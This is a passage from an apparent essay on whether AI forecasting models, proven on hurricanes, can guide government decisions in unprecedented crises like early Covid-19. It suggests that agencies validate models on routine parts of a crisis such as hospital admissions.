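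### Why success with storms does not settle a novel crisis

Hurricane forecasters agree on how to judge a track forecast because they can measure the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. Governments had no such measure for their decisions in the first weeks of Covid-19. They had to weigh deaths against schooling and lost income, and if a country closed its schools, nobody could observe what would have happened had they stayed open. Without agreement on which decisions were mistakes, developers can't train a model to avoid them.

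Google DeepMind (2026) says its model helped the NHC predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica in October 2025. Melissa was the strongest hurricane on record to strike Jamaica, so the case suggests that learned models can do more than repeat the past. But the storm involved the same physics as earlier ones, and forecasters wanted to know the same things about it. In a new kind of crisis, officials may not know which quantity to predict.

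The evidence from storms, trains and cash payments doesn't compare people with models in an unprecedented crisis, so it doesn't show that people would decide better. Officials have no track record in such a crisis either, and a current language model may notice options that an exhausted minister overlooks. An agency can still look for parts of a new crisis that soon become routine. Hospitals admit patients every day, for example, so within a few weeks an agency could check a model's forecasts of admissions against dozens of real figures, though it would have no comparable test of whether to close the schools.
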